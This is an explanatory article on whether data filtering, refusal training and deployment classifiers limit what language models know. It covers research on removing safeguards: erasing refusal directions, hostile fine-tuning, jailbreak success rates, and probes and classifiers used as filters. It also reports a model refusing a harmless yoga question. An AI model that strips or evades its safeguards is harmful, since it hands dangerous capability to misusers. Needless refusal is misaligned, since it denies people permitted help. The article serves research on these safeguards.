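# Can content filters and safety training limit what AI systems learn from human knowledge?

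## How models acquire knowledge and where limits can be placed

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks that produce text. Nearly everything they can say about the world comes from text that people wrote. Developers train them on trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers, reference works and computer code, including knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, such as how pathogens spread or how attackers break into software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

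Developers try to limit what AI models learn and reveal by removing some material before training, training models to decline certain requests, and placing filters between models and their users. Some people argue that these measures achieve little. They say that the training text is too broad for anyone to set limits on what a model learns from it, that refusals hide knowledge without removing it, and that only the filters on deployed systems keep users from reaching it. Judging this argument requires knowing where a model's knowledge comes from and at which points a developer can restrict it.

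### How a model learns

A model consists of weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. Modern models have billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them through a single exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, which is the model's average prediction error:

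L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, xₜ, given the tokens before it. The loss for a token is 0 if its probability was 1, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it was 0.5, and about 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. The program then calculates which direction of small change to each weight would lower the loss, changes all the weights at once, and moves on to the next batch of text.

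Models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. After "The capital of Mongolia is", a model that spreads its guesses over all the world's capitals has a high loss on the next word, while a model whose weights favour "Ulaanbaatar" has almost none. "Knowledge" in this debate means little more than the ability to produce the right continuation or answer. Every token counts equally towards the loss, whether it comes from a page about growing tomatoes or one about growing a dangerous bacterium, and whatever makes either page easier to predict tends to end up in the weights.

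*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually open about the data and shows the scale of training. The larger model has 32 billion weights and processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its first stage of training, in batches of about 8 million. That comes to nearly 690,000 rounds of adjustment and about 170 tokens of text for every weight. A network of that size cannot store its corpus word for word. It may memorise some passages, especially ones that recur often, but most of what it retains is spread across the weights and cannot be looked up by document, so there is no separate file on a subject such as toxicology that developers could delete.

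This first and longest stage is pretraining. In the Olmo project, two shorter stages follow. One uses 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, and the other uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Producing it took over 90 per cent of the project's computing.

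Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer includes requests that the model should decline and rewards it for declining them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies in support of the view that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. But post-training does more than shape how models behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use. It also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.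 Distillation can transfer knowledge too, so developers who have carefully filtered a collection of web pages could let the material they removed back in through another model's answers.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes them, but the model can still use text it has never seen if that text is in its input. Many products use this to add web search. The system fetches pages and adds them to the input, and the model answers from them. A measure that keeps a fact out of the weights therefore does not keep it out of the input.

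### What goes into a corpus

No publicly documented training corpus comes close to containing all of human knowledge. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Olmo team reports how many of the archive's documents remained after each step of preparation, and the shares below are calculated from those counts.

| Step in preparing the Olmo 3 web text | Documents left | Share of the start |
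|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 104 snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetition and text not in English | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The last figure overstates how much knowledge was lost. Two thirds of the documents that reached the deduplication step were exact duplicates, and much of what earlier steps removed was spam. Web pages also make up only about three quarters of the final mix by tokens, with academic documents at 13.6 per cent and code at 6.9 per cent. Some real knowledge is still left out. The crawler that gathered the academic documents did not bypass paywalls, and 108 million of the 238 million unique files it collected survived cleaning.

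Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, report a similar ratio for a second public corpus. They cut 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to a training set of 3.8 trillion, about 1.6 per cent. Their most effective step used a small classifier to score each document for quality and kept the top tenth. The classifier had learned from a collection of instructions with answers and from highly rated posts on a forum where people explain things in simple terms, so text that resembled a clear explanation scored well. It did not assess whether text was dangerous, and a lucid account of how a toxin works would presumably pass more easily than a garbled one.

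Language filtering removes another large share of documents. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) discarded nearly 90 per cent of Common Crawl's documents, including around half of all documents for not being in English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which collects the other languages, reports that about 40 per cent of documents met its English threshold. An English-only corpus therefore omits the other 60 per cent before any quality filtering.

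Developers select their training data in these ways because, as Penedo and colleagues explain, models that learn from unfiltered web text perform poorly. Selection is ordinary practice, and developers used it for every corpus described here. It is still unclear whether they can filter out a particular body of knowledge as well as they filter out low-quality text. Outsiders cannot check what went into the leading commercial models. Li and colleagues point out that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, do not publish their training sets and describe them only coarsely.

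*Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, a research group that studies openly released models, compares models trained with and without biological material that could be misused. The "unfiltered" model learned from text that Li and colleagues' project had already selected for quality, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one more filter.

### Where a developer can intervene

The term "content filter" can mean two things. A training-data filter removes chosen material from the corpus before the model learns from it. This happens once, and if it works, the model lacks certain knowledge. A deployment filter is a classifier that checks every question and answer while the model is in use and blocks some of them. It does not change the model, so its effect ends if someone switches it off.

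It is understandable that people confuse screening training data with screening a deployed system, since the same software can do both. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey of safeguards from the GPT-4 period, describes how OpenAI took classifiers it had developed for deployment and used them to find sexual and violent content in the training data of its image generator DALL-E 3.

A company that says it "filters its training data" may have removed only some kinds of harmful content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filtering harmful content from pretraining data among its safety measures, along with safety post-training. The filtering consisted of removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, so the model could still have learned from texts on dangerous biology. The developers plan to add detection of specific harms later. EleutherAI complains that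 none of the model providers that report filtering for safety describes the method, the amount of data removed or a precise measure of the effect on the model.

Filters are only some of the available tools. A developer can limit knowledge at four points.

The earliest place to set a limit is the training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from biology, where models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Such material is comparatively easy to find because sequence databases generally record which organism an entry comes from. Web pages carry no such label, and word lists are a crude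 substitute. Penedo and colleagues warn that lists meant to catch objectionable sites can easily block medical and legal pages.

After pretraining, the developer can try to remove chosen knowledge from the model's weights, which researchers call unlearning. The third point where a limit can be placed is the model's behaviour, through refusal training. This also changes the weights, but it aims to change how the model responds to requests rather than erase the underlying knowledge.

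The last place to set limits is the system around the model. These limits include deployment filters and control over search tools and databases. Clifford describes several others: standing instructions added to every conversation, procedures that generate several answers and show only the one scored least harmful, and monitoring that lets a company warn or ban a user who keeps asking for forbidden things.

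### The argument, step by step

With these four points in view, the case against meaningful limits runs as follows.

1. Training on a broad corpus teaches a model dangerous knowledge along with everything else.
2. Refusal training changes what a model says and leaves in place what it knows.
3. Developers cannot bound the training itself, because they cannot (a) find the dangerous material, (b) separate it from useful material, (c) keep a model from inferring what they left out, or (d) keep anyone from restoring it later.
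4. Filters and refusals in the deployed system are therefore the only barrier.
5. Those filters and refusals sometimes fail.

Conclusion: nothing meaningfully limits what AI systems can do with human knowledge.

The first premise follows almost directly from how the training loss works, as long as nobody has removed the material from the training data. Some people who reject the conclusion still support the second premise. EleutherAI describes refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge, and regards the many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse) as evidence that suppression is fragile.

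The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and especially on the word "cannot". Read strictly, the premise means that no filter catches every relevant document and that any filtered model can still be made to learn what was removed. That is very likely true, and advocates of filtering do not deny it. EleutherAI says it does not expect a filtered model to withstand further training on unlimited amounts of good material, but it hopes filtering will hold off people who have little such data. The conclusion follows only if filtering also makes no useful difference to what a person with realistic means can get out of a model. That is a question of degree, which only measurement can answer.

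The last step has the same weakness, because a safeguard that sometimes fails can still limit something. How often it fails, for whom, and with how much effort or expense all matter, as does the harm a single failure could do. Clifford worries that one case of misuse could be catastrophic if future models become powerful enough. For harms of that kind, occasional failure is a much more serious problem than it would be for spam.

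Different people defend different parts of the argument, and several of them would reject its conclusion. Premise 3(a), that the material is hard to find, appears in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which acknowledges that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities, or how to scale up reliable methods for identifying what to filter. Premise 3(b), that the material is hard to separate, appears in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a study of filters that remove individual tokens rather than whole documents. It acknowledges that such filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

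The most sweeping version of this argument comes from an online forum thread, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, where the lead author of the *Deep Ignorance* paper discusses his work. A commenter replying to O'Brien argued that a model would reconstruct harmful knowledge with the same internal mechanisms that make it useful elsewhere, so a developer cannot have the usefulness without the ability to reconstruct harmful knowledge. This argument combines premises 3(b) and 3(c). If it were right, it would be decisive, because better filters would not help, but it is so far a conjecture about how models work inside. The same discussion includes a wish that all programming material be filtered out, to make it harder for a dangerous AI to escape human control, and a doubt that any company would agree, because coding ability is so valuable.

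EleutherAI, on the other side, rejects the third premise and therefore the fourth. It started from the intuition that a model without dangerous knowledge will be little help to an attacker even if it never refuses anything, and it reports experiments that support this. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said the aim was models that are safe as delivered and also resist harmful tampering, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ranks data filtering among the most durable defences, on the ground that nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the curation of training data a state-of-the-art method for keeping modified models benign. This agreement is less independent than it may seem,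 because the field is small. The *Framework* cites three studies for its claim, and Stella Biderman, another of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that public work of this kind is rare.

None of these advocates claims that filtering is enough. The *Framework* warns against relying on it alone and recommends defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

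### Open and closed weights

How much of the argument holds depends heavily on how a developer releases a model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users access the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

The developer of a closed model can intervene at all four points and can keep adjusting the last two after release. It can retrain the model to refuse a new kind of request, update a filter overnight or cut off an account. It can also offer different capabilities to different users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. EleutherAI proposes a single filtered model with a database of dual-use material that it can consult only for trusted users.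 Both proposals require that the public model's weights lack the knowledge, so both assume that the third premise is at least partly false.

The fourth premise, that filters form the only barrier, fails for open-weight models because the developer does not control the deployed system. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. Clifford noted that people can often disable filters and standing instructions on a downloaded model by changing a few lines of code, and he cited a study in which researchers undid the safety fine-tuning of several Llama models for under $200. Those figures are old, but the problem remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights after release, that safeguards on them are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. Any limit on an open-weight model must therefore lie in its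 weights. If the third premise is true, no such limit lasts, but if it is false, the choice of training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after the model is downloaded.

Open-weight releases also affect how long limits on closed models last. The Singapore Consensus puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones. If only the filters around a closed model limit access to a capability, that limit lasts about as long as it takes an open-weight model to catch up, unless the open model's developer has kept the knowledge out of it.

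## Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Suppose three models all fail to name the capital of Mongolia. The name never appeared in the first model's training text, so its weights favour no particular city. The second learned the name, but refusal training then taught it to decline questions about Mongolia. The third also learned the name but gives it only if the user first lists a few other countries with their capitals. A user who asks each model once has little way of telling these cases apart.

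Premise 2 of the argument against meaningful limits is that refusal training changes what a model says but not what it knows. If so, a safety-trained model is like the model that declines to discuss Mongolia, not the one that never read about it. Testing this premise requires separate terms for what a model knows, what it can do and what it tends to do.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

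For this debate, a model knows a fact if its weights hold information that lets it produce the fact when the input does not contain it. This leaves aside whether models believe or understand anything. Two of the three models know the capital of Mongolia, and the third does not.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin explain what a model can do by adapting an old analysis of human ability, according to which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Roughly, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. The background conditions are everything around the weights, such as the wording of the question, the standing instructions and the rule for picking each next token. Harding and Sharadin call being directed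 at the task "trying", in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions.

They offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when a part of the question that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when any other part changes. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should answer 58 if the first number becomes 24, and should still answer 57 if the question spells out "plus". A model told to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right but fails the test, as would a model that gave Ulaanbaatar as the capital of every country in Asia.

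A disposition is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Harding and Sharadin write about a model's propensity to try, and recommend measuring it separately from capability when estimating how often a model will do something in practice.

These terms distinguish the three cases. The model that never read about Mongolia lacks both the knowledge and the capability. The model that declines has both but lacks the disposition to answer. The model that needs a few examples first also has both, and it tries to answer, but it fails when the question is worded in an ordinary way. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a gap between competence and performance, like that of an expert on Ming vases who misjudges one in bad light. On their account, a better prompt helps the model use a capability it already has, just as better light helps the expert use an existing skill.

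Harding and Sharadin also recommend that an evaluator give the model many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt, and score the rest. Refusals are discarded too, so they count neither for nor against the capability. An evaluator who scores refusals as wrong answers mistakes unwillingness to answer for ignorance. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that if a model hardly ever tries, the few outputs left to score are weak evidence. The evaluator may then have to look inside the model.

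### What refusal training rewards

Refusal training includes both requests the model should decline and requests that only look dangerous, which it should answer, because a model trained only on refusals soon refuses harmless questions too. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write the desired responses, and training lowers the model's loss on those texts, as in pretraining.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model. People say which of two answers they prefer, and the second model learns from those choices to give any answer a score. The training program then adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In its usual form, the quantity it tries to raise is

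J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, r is the score, and E is the average over many requests and answers. π is the set of probabilities the model now gives to possible answers, and π₀ is the set it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty, where KL measures how far π has moved from π₀ and β sets how much that movement counts.

The score depends only on the request and the text of the answer. If two models both reply "I can't help with that" to a question about a toxin, they receive the same score, even if one still holds the toxin's chemistry in its weights and the other has lost it. Moving probability from the helpful answer to the refusal is enough to raise the score. Once the refusal has nearly all the probability, the score can hardly rise further, and the chemistry can remain in the weights.

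The penalty discourages forgetting. Knowledge of a toxin overlaps with knowledge of medicine, pest control and food safety, so erasing it would change the model's answers to many harmless questions, and each change would move π further from π₀. The harmless requests in the training set also discourage forgetting, because good answers to them earn a high score.

Harding and Sharadin give further reasons to think that this kind of training leaves capabilities intact. It updates the weights far fewer times than the training before it, later fine-tuning easily undoes it, even unintentionally, and suitable prompts bypass it. They conclude that, for most capabilities, the training changes how often a model tries but not how often it succeeds when it does.

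A training objective that does not reward forgetting can still cause some by accident, because the same weights serve many purposes. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) may have found an example in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They trained models to decline unsafe requests and requests beyond the models' own knowledge. The models' general capability and factual correctness fell substantially when the training on unsafe requests came first, but held up when the order was reversed. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to withhold answers in general, which would be further suppression rather than a loss of knowledge. However, forgetting could also explain the lower test scores.

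Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin admit that most people would then say the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. To address this, they draw on work on human abilities, which adds the condition that some way of doing the task must be practically available. For a language model, they suggest measuring availability by the probability that it will produce suitable text. With this condition added, a perfect refusal would remove the capability, and premise 2 would be false as a claim about what models can do, even if the facts were still in the weights. Premise 2 is therefore persuasive partly because real refusals are imperfect.

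Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them, which further complicates the distinction between refusing and not knowing. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a new model. But if a small amount of extra training brings out a capability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and they suggest measuring how hard the capability was to reach by the amount of computing required.

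### Evidence from inside the models

The effort needed to restore a capability is also the best-known evidence for premise 2. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modulates those it already has. They used artificial tasks with explicit rules, which let them check what a model could and could not do. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. The models typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which the researchers call a "wrapper", and this made the capabilities appear to have changed.

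If training had destroyed a capability, relearning it should take about as much training as learning it the first time. In these experiments, further training on a task that needed the wrapped capability revived it after only a few weight updates. Jain and colleagues warn that developers can unintentionally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning the model for an apparently unrelated purpose. Artificial tasks are very different from toxicology, and "rarely" allows for exceptions, but the result fits what one would expect from the training objective.

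Evidence from full-sized chat models came a year later. As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer by a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. If the list is treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Researchers have linked particular directions to features such as the sentiment or language of a text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models mostly stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions when the researchers erased this direction from their activations, and refused harmless instructions when the researchers added it. For example, one of Google's Gemma models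 declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. Once the models stopped refusing, they produced the material they had previously declined to give. If refusal training had worked by removing knowledge, they should have had little to say. But erasing the direction did not always stop the refusals. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with the direction erased gave harmful answers less than 7 per cent of the time with Meta's standing safety instructions, and more than 60 per cent of the time without them.

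In the workshop paper *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) examined four sizes of Qwen 3, a newer family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The figures below give the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful information.

| Qwen 3 model | Unmodified | Without one refusal direction | Without five |
|---|---|---|---|
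| 1.7 billion parameters | 20% | 73% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 19% |

One direction explains most refusals in the smallest model and very few in the largest. Winninger concludes that refusal in large reasoning models occupies several dimensions. Size is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Arditi and colleagues found single directions in models five times as big. Removing one direction from an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which does not reason in this way, also raised its compliance rate from 1 per cent to 77 per cent. Reasoning, or newer methods of safety training, may have spread refusal more widely through the network.

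For the 14-billion-parameter model, even five directions made little difference. Refusal may be more robust in that model, or the method may only have failed to find the right directions. Winninger also reports an unexplained drop in the model's score on a test of general knowledge and says the method may be at fault. Nearly all the results come from one family of models, and other models graded the answers. Grading is difficult when a model has, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, tried and failed. Winninger asks how to grade a model that readily explains how to build a bomb but gives soap as the main ingredient.

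The results in the table concern how hard it is to overcome the larger models' refusals, and they don't suggest that those models had forgotten the material. The early description of refusal as a thin wrapper around what models know, or as a single direction in their activations, may be too simple for current models.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what a model retains after its refusals have broken down. They fine-tuned three code-writing models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, until they complied with about 97 to 98 per cent of a set of harmful requests about computer security. They then trained simple classifiers to predict from the models' activations whether a request was harmful. In the models' later layers, these classifiers would rank a random harmful request above a random benign one more than 97 per cent of the time, about as often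 as before the fine-tuning. The models still had the information they would need to refuse, but it no longer led to a refusal. Tian and colleagues note that, because they trained separate classifiers before and after fine-tuning, their results show that the information survives but not that the original safety mechanism does.

Their experiment concerns a model's ability to recognise harmful requests, which is different from knowing how to carry them out. But it is another case in which fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour and left the information behind it largely intact. They also found that a reply can open with a refusal and still go on to harmful content. In one of the fine-tuned models, this happened with 22 of the 32 requests that had at least a 90 per cent probability of drawing an opening refusal.

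### When a model declines because it does not know

Developers also train models to decline questions they cannot answer, so that the models make up fewer facts. A model that replies "I can't provide that" may therefore be following a rule, or it may not know the answer. Son and colleagues investigated whether the two kinds of refusal work the same way inside a model.

Prompts that elicit the two kinds usually differ in topic, length and style, and any of these differences could show up in the activations. To limit these differences, the researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts in 20 categories, from personal data to computer security. One prompt in each set is unanswerable, such as a request for the phone number of somebody who does not exist. Another makes the same request about a real and sensitive target. Each of these two prompts has an almost identically worded control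 that a model should answer.

The models were Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their developers had already given them some refusal training, often without publishing the details, so a difference between the two kinds of refusal might only reflect how a particular model had been trained. Son and colleagues therefore made a second version of each model and trained the three new versions in the same way, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe ones. They analysed both the original and retrained versions, and kept only sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

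They recorded each model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything, and calculated the average shift from the control prompts to the prompts that the model refused. This gave one direction for ignorance and one for safety. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and, with so many dimensions, nearly always close to 0 if they are unrelated. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. The part they shared made up roughly 85 to 90 per cent of each direction's squared length.

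The overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their controls was also 80 to 86 per cent accurate on the unanswerable prompts. A classifier trained on the unanswerable prompts was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on the unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend mostly on the shared component, and that refusals from ignorance depend more on a later stage, which reflects whether the question has an answer.

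Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety become sharply distinct only in the last layers. The direction they share raises the probability of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowers that of "yes" and "sure". The remaining difference separates words like "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "based" and "presently", which tend to introduce remarks about what information is available. Adding either the ignorance direction or the safety direction to a model's activations generally made it refuse harmless questions more often, with a strong effect in Llama and a weaker one in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal influenced the reason the model gave. The researchers call this process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the refusal is determined first and the reason for it later.

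This complicates premise 2, because the wording of a refusal is poor evidence of its cause. Much the same internal signal precedes both kinds of refusal, and the stated reason comes late. Activations are better evidence for researchers who can inspect them. The shared signal may also mean that training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it slightly more likely to decline questions it cannot answer, and vice versa, though Son and colleagues did not test that.

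The study is less informative about the comparison that matters most for training-data filters. Its unanswerable prompts mostly ask about fictional or unsupported things, which no model could know. None of them tests a real fact that a developer had kept out of a model's training. A model with such a gap might recognise it, or might confidently invent an answer. The researchers also chose prompts on which every model behaved as intended, which leaves out the borderline cases that trouble users.

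If both kinds of refusal share a direction, an evaluator who weakens one to test a model will probably weaken the other too. The model may then start answering questions about people who do not exist. Its willingness to answer would not prove that it knows the answer, so the evaluator has to check separately whether its answers are right.

### What is left when the refusals are gone

People can remove an open-weight model's refusals with fairly little computing power. What they gain depends on what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gain in two model families, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

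The researchers measured models' willingness to answer separately from their knowledge. To test willingness, they used a language model to help write more than a thousand openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and counted how often each model complied. To test knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related subjects that are harmless in themselves. They counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they could record a choice even when the model would have refused to reply in words.

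Removing the models' safeguards hardly changed their knowledge scores. On the biology questions, where guessing would yield 25 per cent, accuracy ranged from around 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, with or without safeguards. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous questions, while the modified ones complied with up to 95 per cent. This is the most direct evidence on premise 2, because the tests measured knowledge itself before and after the safeguards were removed.

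Dombrowski and colleagues then multiplied the two figures to get what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when a model's safeguards are removed. For most of the Llama models as released, the product stayed below 0.05 because their refusals held compliance close to zero, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied more readily. Without safeguards, the product grew with model size, so the gap widens as models grow. At 95 per cent compliance, for example, the product would be about 0.52 for a model with 55 per cent accuracy and 0.81 for one with 85 per cent. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Someone who tested only the released versions would conclude that a large model was about as safe as a small one.

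The researchers call the product a rough proxy. It multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by accuracy on harmless ones, and if a model is less accurate on dangerous questions, the gap looks larger than it is. Picking the right option out of four is also easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work. One of the two methods of removing safeguards lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though their multiple-choice scores did not show this loss. The other method left quality about the same. All the models were released in 2024, and their refusals came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to make them hard to remove.

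The obvious way to find out what a refusing model knows is to test a version that never learned to refuse. Normally only the developer can do this, either by saving a copy from before refusal training or by repeating the rest of post-training without the refusals. Repeating post-training is better, because a base model answers questions clumsily and could do badly for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Giving the refusing and non-refusing versions the same test shows how much of a low score is due to refusal.

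Developers of open-weight models have more reason than most to test their models both with and without refusals, because users can remove the refusals themselves. Dombrowski and three colleagues found little public evidence that they did. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a short safety evaluation of the model with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. These findings cover disclosures up to 2025, and companies may test more than they publish. Dombrowski and colleagues have argued that AI companies should report results from before and after they apply safety measures.

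### What refusal still limits in a closed model

Premise 2 thus holds up well as a claim about models, but much less follows from it about users. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model is able to do from what a person is able to do with it, and refusal affects what the person can do even where it doesn't change what the model can do. They similarly distinguish a generic ability from an ability in a particular deployment. Someone who uses a closed model through a website can change practically nothing except the wording of a request, so what they can do with the model depends on whether they can find a wording that gets an answer.

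Most people who simply ask a model for dangerous information get no answer, whether the model refuses or doesn't know. The Llama 3 models that complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests had open weights, but people who used them unmodified were in much the same position as customers of a closed model. In Winninger's tests, the unmodified Qwen 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters answered at most 2 per cent of harmful requests.

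People who word their requests carefully can get more harmful answers, though how many more varies widely between models. Arditi and colleagues include comparison figures from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When users asked directly, Llama 2 models gave harmful answers at most 0.5 per cent of the time, and jailbreak prompts that other people had written raised this only to 0.6 per cent. For Qwen models of the same period, such prompts raised the rate from 7–9.5 per cent to 28–42 per cent. An attack in which a computer searched for a separate jailbreak for each request succeeded against Llama 2 about a third of the time, but Dombrowski and colleagues note that some such attacks need direct access to the weights, which users of a closed model do not have. These models are old, and both jailbreaks and defences have advanced since. Even so, the same kind of training produced refusals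 of very different strength, some of which stopped nearly everyone without specialist tools.

The provider of a closed model can back up its refusals with deployment filters and block people who keep probing. It can lose some of this advantage by letting customers fine-tune the model on their own data, as several companies do, because customers can then alter the weights without holding them. But the company still runs the training, so it can add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Tian and colleagues had this situation in mind, and in their experiments a defence along these lines cut the rate of harmful compliance after hostile fine-tuning by 72 percentage points on average, compared with unprotected fine-tuning. The defence protects the model's refusals but does not remove any of its knowledge.

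## Filters on deployed systems and the "only barrier" claim

A provider can supplement refusals with filters that check the traffic between users and the model. Premise 4 of the argument is that these filters and refusals are the only barrier between users and dangerous knowledge. Premise 5 is that they sometimes fail, which the companies that build them admit.

### How a filter decides

A deployment filter estimates how likely each exchange between a user and a model is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer, cuts it off partway or hands the request to a weaker model.

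A second language model usually does the scoring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trains one. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the filter should block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for the items on the list. The researchers vary these examples by translating and paraphrasing them and by adding known jailbreaks, then train the filter on the results. If a new danger comes up, they can change the list and train a new filter without changing the model it protects.

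In this design, one classifier reads the user's question and another reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. A user may therefore see only the start of an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a much cheaper detector called a probe. The protected model computes activations for every token anyway, and the probe calculates a score directly from them:

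p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe finds the w and b that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word does not end a conversation. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

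A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent people. Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the people a filter stops will be innocent even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest. In every million exchanges, it will stop nine or ten dangerous ones and about 500 harmless ones.

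### What the filters cost and what they stop

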